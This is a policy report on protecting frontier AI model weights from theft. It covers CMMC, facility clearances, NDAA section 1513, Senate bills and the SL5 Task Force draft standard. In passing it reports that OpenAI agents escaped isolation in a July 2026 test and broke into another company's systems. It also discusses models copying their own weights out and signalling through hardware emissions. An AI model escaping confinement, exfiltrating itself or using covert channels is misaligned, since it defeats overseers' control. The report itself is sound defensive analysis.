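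Even a perfect enclave would not stop distillation, in which a customer uses a model's answers to train a smaller model to imitate it. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek used OpenAI's o1 this way to build R1. Nevo contrasted AI models with cryptographic keys, because engineers know from decades of experience that a device can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. CMMC has no controls for this kind of copying because the files it protects, such as missile drawings, cannot be queried the way a model can.

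### Colluding employees and AI agents

CMMC protects against a disloyal administrator mainly by dividing duties among employees, which is meant to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". It is not meant to stop two administrators who work together. SP 800-172 has a rule requiring two authorized people to approve critical actions, but the Pentagon left it out of Level 3. A certified company could therefore let one person approve the copying of its most sensitive files.

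RAND would require at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code at SL3. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve copying the full weights. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights would also have to wait, for example 24 hours, so that others have time to object. The delay also helps against outsiders, because without it a hacker who controls two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

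Labs now also give AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, access to their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test communicated with each other, although they were supposed to be isolated, and broke into another company's systems. The evaluator METR investigated the incident and published its findings that August. OpenAI had started these agents itself, so defenses that only block outsiders would have been little help.

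Some CMMC requirements suit AI agents well. The access rules cover "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", so a lab would have to identify each agent and limit what it can do. But the personnel rules are about people, and an agent has no criminal record or debts to check. A lab can also start thousands of copies of an agent in the time it takes to interview one job candidate.

Agents could also weaken the rule that two people must approve a change. If two copies of the same model review it, a hidden instruction that works on one will probably work on the other. RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people would also do little to restrict access if each person could pass theirs to a hundred agents. A lab could address both problems by reserving these approvals for humans and denying agents access to the stored weights. Hardware caps on outbound data would also help, because they slow a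 transfer whether a person or an agent starts it.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

A radar's detection range can stay sensitive for as long as the radar is in service, but a model may be worth stealing for only a few months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were some months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap is six months, a thief who takes 200 days to copy a new model gets nothing better than the open-weight models available by then.

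This makes caps more attractive, because they only have to delay a thief until the model is out of date. RAND similarly wrote that a slow transfer makes a theft less useful as well as less feasible. But a thief taking a compressed copy under a cap of 10 GB a day would finish in 50 days and still have more than four months of advantage.

The same reasoning is a weaker argument for relaxing security in general. A state could do a lot in four months with a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It could also steal a model before its release, or stay inside the lab's network and take each new one. The gap could widen if the developers of open models fell behind or stopped publishing their weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic insights behind them, which might help a rival for longer than the model itself.

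CMMC's schedule is slow compared with the pace of AI development. A lab may release several generations of models during the three years a certificate lasts, and the 180 days allowed for closing minor gaps could be most of the time a particular model is worth stealing.

### How labs describe their own security

Labs do not describe their security using a common measure. Mitch and colleagues reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had published by 2025. Between them, these frameworks drew on sources including SP 800-53, RAND's report, National Security Agency guidance, an international standard for managing AI, and SOC 2, an audit framework from an accountants' association. This mix makes it hard for outsiders to tell which lab is more secure, or whether any of them could resist an attack by a state.

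An outside audit would help most if it tested whether the weights could get out. An auditor checking a lab against a general standard may confirm that the lab manages passwords and keeps logs without trying to move a large file off the network. RAND includes two tests at SL4 that check this more directly. In one, software inside the weight storage keeps trying to copy itself and reach the internet. In the other, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for any way to get information out.

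CMMC Level 3 requires a penetration test every year, but the testers do not have to try to steal model weights. A lab could meet the requirement without anyone learning how long it would take to steal its best model.

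## Could a commercial AI lab hold a facility clearance?

A commercial AI lab could probably get a facility clearance, and several companies that build frontier models already have agreements to put those models on classified networks. But the rules that come with a clearance protect the government's secrets, and they would not cover most of the lab's own models.

Suppose a lab in San Francisco sells a chatbot to the public. It has subsidiaries in London and Tokyo, and its investors include a Singaporean state fund and a Japanese technology group. The Navy wants the lab to adapt a model to analyze Secret sonar recordings.

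### The sponsor

The lab could not begin the clearance process without the Navy as its sponsor, because wanting to protect its own models better is not a reason for a clearance. Their agreement does not have to be an ordinary purchase. The NISPOM, as published by eCFR, also covers grants, licenses and cooperative research, so an agency could sponsor a lab for joint research on how well models can hack. The Department of Homeland Security can also share classified information under a program for critical infrastructure, but its approval is not equivalent to a facility clearance.

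The San Francisco company meets the requirement to be organized and located in the United States. The London and Tokyo subsidiaries do not, but DCSA processes parents and subsidiaries separately and could clear the American company without them.

The lab could not use the Navy contract to vet its whole staff. The NISPOM requires contractors to request as few clearances as the work allows, and not to build up "a cache of cleared employees." If 40 engineers worked on the sonar project, the lab could not request clearances for its other researchers.

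The clearance also depends on the lab keeping its classified work. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and stripped it of its military contracts, as Kahn (2026) reported. A lab in that position could lose its clearance and leave the NISP, while its models would still be as valuable to a thief.

The threat of losing defense work may have little influence on a large lab. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, though it questioned whether investors had fully accounted for the risk of further government action. A company that can raise money at that valuation without Pentagon work can refuse security requirements it dislikes.

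### The foreign investors

DCSA would then look at who owns the lab. For example, GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, was one of the six investors that led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. Temasek, which Singapore's government owns, and MGX, which is backed by the Abu Dhabi state, were among the other investors, according to GIC (2026). All three have ties to foreign governments, so DCSA would probably examine them more closely than a private fund.

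The foreign funds probably have little power over the company. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public leaves its founders in control. If none of the foreign funds can elect a director or has a right to a board seat, a board resolution might be enough. The board would name each foreign shareholder, state how many shares it holds, and certify every year that these shareholders can be kept away from classified information.

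OpenAI's backers include SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor (Reuters, 2026). If such an investor had a right to a board seat but no control, DCSA could use a security control agreement, which would not limit the classified information the company could access. The same kind of agreement could cover the imagined lab's Japanese shareholder. The lab would need a special security agreement, or something stricter, only if a foreign investor effectively owned or controlled it.

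SpaceX, which acquired the AI lab xAI in February 2026, is a harder case. That month two senators, Warren and Kim (2026), asked the Pentagon whether SpaceX had to take measures against foreign influence. They cited press reports, based partly on court testimony, that Chinese investors had bought shares through offshore funds and in some cases directly. They acknowledged that no public information shows how much of the company these investors own or whether they have any influence, so the reports do not establish that SpaceX is under FOCI. But a board resolution is a poor remedy for investment through a Cayman Islands fund, because the board cannot name shareholders it does not know about.

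Going public makes small shareholders harder to track. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares has to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a company worth $1 trillion with one class of shares, a foreign investor could hold almost $50 billion of stock without passing that threshold.

Foreign influence can also come through contracts. Hoffman and colleagues reported that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If a lab depended on a foreign landlord's data center, that landlord might have more leverage than a nonvoting shareholder. DCSA could ask the lab to change the lease.

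None of this would prevent a typical lab from holding a clearance. Foreign-owned defense companies operate under heavier restrictions, and the lab could choose from several remedies.

### Are the weights classified?

The Navy's version of the model would probably be classified, because the lab would produce it for the government and someone who had its weights might be able to recover details of the Secret recordings it was trained on. The original model would stay unclassified because the lab trained it with its own money. The two could be almost identical, so a spy who wanted the model's general abilities would target the original on the commercial servers instead.

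The government could not easily extend the classification rules to cover the original. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets out other limits in Executive Order 13526 besides the ownership test. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, or classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. A better method of training models might well count as basic research.

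A president could rewrite the order, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that no agency has standing authority to classify AI research and that courts would expect Congress to grant that authority. Two older laws do let the government restrict knowledge that private people create without a government contract.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the Manhattan Project's controls on information about atomic energy, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002), a history from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Restricted Data is "born secret," meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, wherever that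 person works, whereas ordinary secrets become classified when an official decides they should be.

The government tested this doctrine in 1979, when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, accepting that public facts could become dangerous when combined. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

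In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson apply the Atomic Energy Act to AI. They suggest that an open model's weights might be Restricted Data if anyone could retrieve a bomb design from them. With a closed model, whose developer can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. This argument is plausible but narrow. It depends on the model containing information about nuclear weapons, so it would not cover a model that is excellent at finding software flaws but has no knowledge of physics.

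Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and the nuclear rules are a useful precedent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company can get a permit to use Restricted Data about civil nuclear energy in its own business. An AI law could also tie secrecy duties to a permit, so that a lab would have those duties whether or not it worked for the Pentagon.

The First Amendment would be the main legal obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That could be hard to show for a technique that merely makes training cheaper. Mark and Scher think weights are less protected, because weights are instructions for a machine, while engineers write training algorithms partly to communicate with each other. The Supreme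 Court has not settled the question. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could restrict weights more easily than algorithmic insights, although clearances are best suited to protecting insights.

An AI secrecy law would also need an agency that can issue rules quickly. Mark and Scher say ordinary rulemaking includes two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment between them. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule, and a model can become much less valuable to a thief in that time. They recommend that Congress exempt the agency from the reviews and comment period.

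### Invention secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to all fields of technology, but only to people who apply for a patent. The Patent Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defense agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the inventor gets a secrecy order, which the government must renew each year in peacetime. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can face a fine, imprisonment or loss of the patent. Inventors have a right to compensation under the law, but a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real" (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

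At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received between zero and 29 new orders a year from 2020 to 2024.

A lab can avoid the law entirely by not filing for a patent. It has little reason to patent its weights or most of its training methods, since it can keep them as trade secrets. Even if it did file, an order might come too late, because American patent law lets inventors publish first and apply up to a year later. Nestor would narrow this exception for inventions that fall under the act. The change would help with labs that publish their research, but not with those that neither publish nor patent.

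### Selling to the public and to the Pentagon

Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, through which labs earn most of their income. Labs therefore put a separate copy of the model on the classified network for government users and serve the public from other copies.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements of this kind with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some were already under contract and others were still settling details. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon left out Anthropic, which had an earlier classified agreement, after a dispute between them over ethical limits on the use of AI in war.

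OpenAI has published the most detail. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company's models will run only in the cloud, not on equipment such as drones. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, including classifiers that check how people use the model. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI, or a part of it, probably has a facility clearance, because contractor employees normally need a cleared employer before they can see classified information, but the announcement does not mention one.

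This arrangement separates the staff as well as the computers. Uncleared staff can keep improving the commercial model, and cleared staff can bring new versions into the classified network. Sharing what they learn there is harder. If the model misreads a Secret report, a cleared engineer cannot show the report to an uncleared colleague who might know the cause, and has to reproduce the fault with unclassified text.

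### A cleared unit or a cleared company

The imagined lab would probably choose a cleared unit, perhaps a subsidiary with its own managers, building and network. Most of the lab's researchers could then work as before, and the lab would pay for extra security only where it handles the Navy's recordings. This is a sensible way to protect the recordings, but it does almost nothing to protect the commercial weights or the training methods that uncleared staff discuss.

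The lab could enlarge the unit to include the few people who can copy the weights. But under the NISPOM these people could not get clearances just to guard company property. The government would have to give them classified work or change the rules.

Clearing the whole company would protect training methods better, because investigators would have vetted nearly everyone who heard about them. Vetting on this scale is possible, since the FBI checked the nearly 129,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. But a lab's many foreign researchers would be harder to clear. Waiting times would be another problem. If a lab hired 1,000 people a year and each waited the contractor average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, about 670 would be waiting at any time. Interim clearances would shorten the wait for some.

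Secrecy can also slow research, even as it holds back a rival. Mark and Scher recount that American physicists in 1940 withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This is a good argument for guarding important insights. But the Germans suffered because nobody corrected their mistake, and a lab that divides researchers into sealed groups risks leaving its own mistakes uncorrected. Secrecy may also give a lab a shorter lead today, because several labs are working on similar problems and are likely to find the same answer.

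Outsiders could no longer see what happens inside a fully cleared lab. If the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 break-in had been running on a classified network, the evaluator METR would have needed cleared investigators and the government's permission to publish its findings. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but only people with authorized access can use its procedure for challenging a classification. A lab's own cleared safety researchers, such as OpenAI's, can catch some problems, but they work for the company they are checking. A law that required clearances throughout a lab would therefore also need to give independent evaluators access and a way to report their findings to Congress.

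## Congress orders an AI extension of CMMC, December 2025 onward

In December 2025, Congress directed the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys and put them into contracts. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, contains the instruction. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind and predicts that it will influence AI security standards outside defense because the Pentagon buys so much.

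Unlike the rules on CUI, section 1513 covers a company's own model weights. This fills one of the main gaps in the older systems, but only for companies that do business with the Pentagon.

### What the law requires

The Pentagon must write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, the framework has to address at least:

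- risks to and from the Pentagon's own workforce, including insider threats
- training for staff in AI security
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data
- tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data
- security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reports
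- commercial products that could do the monitoring

The Pentagon can add to this list. It would have to in order to deal with disloyal lab employees, because the law mentions insider threats only in connection with the Pentagon's workforce.

The framework must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. As far as feasible, the Pentagon must draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-171, and extend its existing programs, including CMMC. It must then amend its contract regulations, "or take other similar action," to make contractors follow the framework. The requirements should fit each company's work, so a firm that only stores a model might have to guard its servers but not explain how the developer checked the training data.

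Congress also required the Secretary of Defense to weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that provisions like this spare the country a choice between innovation and security. That is too optimistic, since the law requires the Secretary to make that trade-off.

The Pentagon may well favor speed when weighing it against risks such as tampering. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, which contains the line "speed wins." They want Congress to check that the department gives those risks serious weight.

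### Which companies and files are covered

If the Army buys access to a lab's commercial chatbot, DFARS 7012 requires the lab to protect the Army's CUI and the computers that hold it. Under section 1513, the Pentagon could also set security requirements for the chatbot's weights, source code and training data, the software that tests whether it is trustworthy, and details of the methods used to develop it. Those details include many of the algorithmic insights that the CUI rules don't cover.

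The Army's copy of the model and the public's copy may have identical weights, so a serious rule would also have to cover the lab's other servers that hold those weights.

Some of the wording suggests a narrower rule. The framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Pentagon from using AI, so a lab could argue that theft of its commercial copy endangers the country but is not a risk of the Army's use. The law also covers only systems the Pentagon has acquired. A lab's newest model, still in testing, would probably fall outside the rule until the Pentagon bought it, even though a foreign state might want that model most.

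Section 1513 covers companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such a system, including cloud providers as well as labs. But if the Army bought a chatbot from a cloud provider that had licensed it from a lab, only the provider would have an agreement with the Pentagon. DFARS 7012 deals with this by requiring contractors to pass the clause on to their subcontractors. Section 1513 doesn't call for this, so the Pentagon would have to add the requirement when it writes the contract rule.

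### The strictest requirements

The Pentagon must prioritize the most capable AI systems, which interest hackers most. The strictest requirements should provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for things like intelligence, weapons and classified information.

This goes well beyond CMMC. RAND placed CMMC Level 3 at SL3 and protection like that for Top Secret compartmented information at SL5. National security systems vary too much to match a single RAND level, but the comparison suggests that Congress wanted defenses against nation-state attackers. To require such defenses, the Pentagon would have to go beyond NIST's existing lists.

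Section 1513 does not define "highly capable." Mitch and colleagues had suggested a threshold based on the computing power used in training, but Congress told the Pentagon to rely on risk assessments and reports about threats. Congress's approach is sensible because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, but it means a lab cannot tell in advance which of its models will need the most expensive protection.

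Congress also wanted any additional requirements to suit all Pentagon software where feasible, though it allowed special components for highly capable AI. The Pentagon would need that exception for some of the most useful measures, such as capping outbound data based on the size of a model's weights.

### What the Pentagon has delivered

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of the framework or of a proposed contract clause. Congress had set no deadline for either. It had asked only for a progress update and an implementation plan with timelines.

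Other sections of the same act require related work, some of it with firmer dates:

| Section | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1513 | Security framework and contract rule | None |
| 1513 | Update to Congress | June 16, 2026 |
| 1512 | Security policy for AI the Pentagon uses | June 16, 2026 |
| 1512 | Report on the Pentagon's AI security | August 31, 2026 |
| 1533 | Standard method for assessing AI models | June 1, 2027 |
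| 1533 | Assessments of major AI systems | January 1, 2028 |

It is unclear whether Congress received the June update. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* noted only that the deadline had passed. The Pentagon must send the update to the congressional defense committees but does not have to publish it, so the lack of a public update is weak evidence that the Pentagon did nothing.

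The policy under section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own use of AI. It must cover risks such as unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The August report should identify gaps in current practice and any further powers or money the Pentagon needs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Its findings could help with section 1513, since the Pentagon can write better requirements for suppliers if it knows where its own AI is exposed.

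Section 1533's assessments also cover security, so they overlap with section 1513. The assessments are required only for systems with at least 500 Pentagon users a year, and they exclude systems used solely for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. They also worry about the schedule, because developers release new frontier models many times a year and the first assessments are not due until 2028.

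Congress endorsed CMMC in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, but the contract rule did not take effect until almost six years later. At the same pace, an AI rule would arrive in late 2031. The Pentagon could move faster by changing contract terms directly, as it did in 2024 when it told contracting officers to keep using Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171.

### Building on a suspended program

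The suspension of CMMC's outside audits in July 2026 did not repeal section 1513, which does not mention outside audits. The section's instruction to build on existing programs applies only as far as feasible, so the Pentagon could also base the AI requirements on something else.

But the suspension removed the parts of CMMC that would have been most useful for AI. The Pentagon can still require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). Contracting officers cannot currently require Level 3, the only level that addresses attackers such as state intelligence services.

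An AI rule attached to what is left of CMMC would therefore let labs assess their own security against a list of requirements that is too weak for their most valuable models. Leading labs have better engineers than most machine shops and might do this more competently. But they also have more to lose from an honest low score, since fixing the problem could delay a model worth billions of dollars.

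CMMC has no category that fits commercial model weights, which are usually neither federal contract information nor CUI. To extend the program to them, the Pentagon would have to add a condition such as "hosts a covered AI system" and decide which computers assessors should examine.

DCSA's process for authorizing classified computer systems is separate from CMMC and may be a better base for the strictest requirements. But the agency is already short of staff and has little reason to know how a commercial lab runs a model on thousands of chips, so it would need new staff and new standards.

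The two efforts also conflict, because the CMMC task force set out to reduce costs for contractors, while section 1513 would add requirements for some of them. The Pentagon could reconcile these aims by easing requirements for small suppliers and tightening them for a handful of AI companies, which can afford it. There is no public evidence that it has decided to do so.

### The AI security playbook

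Congress had also considered an approach that did not depend on contracts. An intelligence authorization bill included an instruction to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft and espionage. According to ClearanceJobs, the playbook would cover cybersecurity, model weights, insider threats, clearance decisions, network access and counterintelligence. The Director of National Intelligence would consult AI developers, researchers and agencies including NIST and the Pentagon.

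The playbook would have dealt with people more directly than section 1513 does. ClearanceJobs expected it to create a surge in demand for cleared AI specialists. That seems doubtful unless the rules also change, because labs cannot get clearances for employees who have no classified work.

It is unclear whether the instruction became law or whether the intelligence agencies carried it out. A playbook would only be advice, so a lab could reject the measures as too expensive. Its main value would be the government's knowledge of how foreign intelligence services steal technology, which labs can't easily get elsewhere.

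### Proposals in 2026

The House passed its defense bill for fiscal year 2027 in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Basumallik and colleagues describe House and Senate draft provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon, using AI agents and encouraging competition among suppliers. None of the provisions they describe would change section 1513.

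A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8, when it had not yet become law. It includes a pilot program on automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a stronger measure, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Their bill would mostly apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. Such a company would have to tell the Pentagon how it protects its models and who can reach the weights. It would also have to:

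- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- certify at least every 90 days that the information it has given is still accurate and complete

The bill would require a lab to report the loss of its commercial weights within 72 hours. DFARS 7012 sets the same deadline, but that clause concerns defense information, so a lab that lost only commercial weights might have nothing to report under it.

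Another Senate bill, S. 4656, defines incidents similarly. The text published by govinfo includes the theft or unauthorized copying of weights and mentions cases in which a model acts autonomously. The reference to autonomous action is useful after the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, because a rule written only for human thieves might not cover a model that copies its own weights.

The security guidance in the Banks and Gillibrand bill would be voluntary. If the Pentagon learned, for example, that 2,000 people at a lab could copy the model's weights, the bill would give it no power to make the lab reduce that number. The Pentagon could refuse to renew the lab's contract, but it would then lose access to the model and the lab's reports.

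### Anthropic and the reach of a purchasing rule

This weakness has already appeared in practice. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, including Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic then disputed the company's limits on military use of Claude, particularly for some kinds of surveillance and warfare. The Pentagon cut Anthropic's military contracts in February 2026 and left the company out of the classified agreements it announced in May. Vincent reported in October that the dispute was still going on.

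If the rule under section 1513 had been in force that winter, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude's weights because it was a Pentagon supplier. The rule would have stopped applying to the company if it no longer had a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over an issue other than the cost of security, which critics of purchasing rules usually warn will drive labs away. The company had asked the government for technical security standards in 2025. A purchasing rule can therefore stop covering a lab that is willing to follow it, for reasons unrelated to security.

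Contracts may still give the Pentagon leverage despite one dispute. Eight other companies made agreements in May. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that technology companies were offering ideas to keep their federal contracts. These companies evidently want the business, and the Pentagon could ask for a lot in return.

But a foreign state may need to steal only one leading model. If seven labs protect their weights well and the eighth has no contract, an intelligence service can target the eighth.

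### The June 2026 executive order

The White House took a different approach with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order promotes the use of AI in cyber defense and rejects a licensing regime for AI development. It also calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Three days later, Trump directed the Pentagon in a memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up its purchases of advanced models.

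Early access can cover a lab that sells nothing to the Pentagon, if the lab agrees. Officials could learn that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers before anyone outside the lab uses it. The Pentagon needs this kind of information to apply section 1513, which ties the level of protection to how dangerous a theft would be.

But testing a model does not protect its weights, which a thief can copy as soon as they exist, and that may be long before the government sees the model. Sharing a model for 30 days also does not commit a lab to guarding it. Section 1513 could require labs to guard their models, but only if they supply the Pentagon. A lab that has no Pentagon contract and declines to share its models would avoid both Section 1513 and the testing. The government can still restrict such a lab through export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic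 that same month.

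## A draft standard for state-level threats, March 2026

The SL5 Task Force, a private nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, wrote its own requirements for stopping the most capable states while the Pentagon's framework under section 1513 remained unpublished. It released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and updated it in June. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029. No law, regulation or government contract requires anyone to follow the standard.

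*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalog's wording, fills in its blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain commands, which each organization chooses. Under the overlay, labs should concentrate on operations involving their most sensitive models, and one of the two approvers must be a custodian of the weights.

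The draft has 43 controls in 10 of the catalog's families. Eleven deal with networks and communications, nine with suppliers and three with personnel screening and agreements. A lab that met all 43 would still be far from SL5, because it would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, such as the one for Pentagon cloud systems that hold Secret information. The task force plans to add those in later versions.

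### Why buildings, chips and staff come first

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. Six months is enough time to tighten software settings but not to build a shielded data center or vet a new workforce. The first version therefore covers only measures that labs have to plan years ahead.

The chip requirements may take the longest to meet. The draft requires AI chips that keep weights in memory the surrounding server cannot read, refuse to run unsigned code, encrypt what they send to other chips and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do only part of this, because they rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and their security design does not cover physical attacks. Current chips also lack a defense against an intruder who combines several permitted operations into a forbidden one, such as copying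 out the weights piece by piece. Manufacturers have to add these features before sending a design to the factory, so a lab that asks too late has to wait for another generation of chips.

To keep the option open, a lab would therefore have to pay for special buildings and negotiate over chip designs before it knew whether any of its models would need them, while a competitor could spend the same money on training.

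Thiergart and colleagues justify this by pointing to their main use case, a lab that has nearly automated its own AI research. They expect such a lab to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, which would make isolation less costly. If a lab still gets most of its income from customers in 2028, the design will suit it less well.

### The separate network and its weight enclaves

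Under the draft, a lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet or to the lab's ordinary systems. This network contains weight enclaves, isolated groups of computers that hold the weights of "covered models", the models the lab itself decides need SL5 protection. The lab trains, fine-tunes and runs these models in an enclave, and also studies their inner workings there, because each of these tasks requires direct access to the weights.

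A researcher trying a new training method would write the code on a workstation elsewhere in the separate network. The code would have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it could run in the enclave, and she would get back only the results. She could not open a session inside the enclave and change the code as she went. This would be a large change for researchers who are used to adjusting an idea a minute after seeing the result.

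The rules are looser outside the enclaves. A covered model can design experiments from inside an enclave, and its code can run in confined environments on the wider network without a full human review. This allows fast automated research but depends on the confinement working, and confinement failed with OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The draft counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions.

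Under the draft, hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed. CMMC has no such limit. The draft gives no figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model, and it states that a limit works only if the weights are much larger than the useful output. To send less data, a lab can delete a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or send out only a short plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside write the code.

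The separate network has no publicly accessible parts, so a lab could not serve customers from it. RAND's version of SL5 had made an exception for customers. A lab that released a covered model to the public would have to run another copy elsewhere, under weaker protection, and a thief could target that copy instead. The design is therefore most useful for unreleased models and the research behind them, though Section 1513 would probably not cover those models.

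### Links between sites

The separate network can extend to several data centers and an office in a city such as San Francisco. This partly addresses Dean Ball's warning about rural North Dakota, though engineers would work in windowless rooms without their phones.

The draft requires traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The National Security Agency applies the same "Rule of Two" when it protects classified information with commercial products. The draft calls for devices validated to a fairly high commercial standard, because the agency's certified encryptors are available only to the government and its contractors.

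The rules for weight enclaves are stricter. Each must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another. To move more data than the outbound cap allows, staff would have to carry it on encrypted drives. That is manageable for occasionally copying a model, since the 2 TB of weights in the earlier example would fit on one drive. But it could rule out training a single model across several data centers, which normally exchange updates far more often than staff could deliver drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging updates once a day for some kinds of training, but call the idea speculative. They also ask outside experts whether long-distance links can be secured against a state at all.

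The separate network would not stop data poisoning if the lab itself brought in text that an attacker had planted. The draft requires labs to hold all outside data in a staging area, screen it automatically and have people review suspicious items. It concedes that even the best screening tools cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

### What the draft takes from classified practice

The task force based its building rules on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the construction of SCIFs, the rooms where the government and its contractors keep compartmented intelligence. The draft requires every computer with access to the protected network to be in such a space, called a Red Zone. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles sound, and it has no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors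 so that nobody can follow a colleague in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open and within 15 minutes if it is locked away.

Red Zones also need shielding against eavesdroppers who pick up the faint radio signals that electronics emit. Racks that run covered models need a second layer that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The second layer is required partly because a capable model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

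A lab can adopt a smaller set of the ICD 705 rules if it is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, and needs more of them if it also wants to prevent sabotage or protect its algorithms. The draft does not list which rules belong to which set. It also changes several parts of classified practice:

| Subject | Classified practice | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What gets protection | Information that officials have classified | Models and secrets that the lab selects |
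| Who accredits the site | The government | The lab's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Who can enter without an escort | People with the required clearance | People with the lab's own SenL-5 grade, with two present at all times |
| Background questionnaire | SF-86 | A "Private SF-86" |
| Cables leaving the secure area | Hardened, alarmed conduit for unencrypted traffic | The same conduit for all enclave traffic, even if encrypted |

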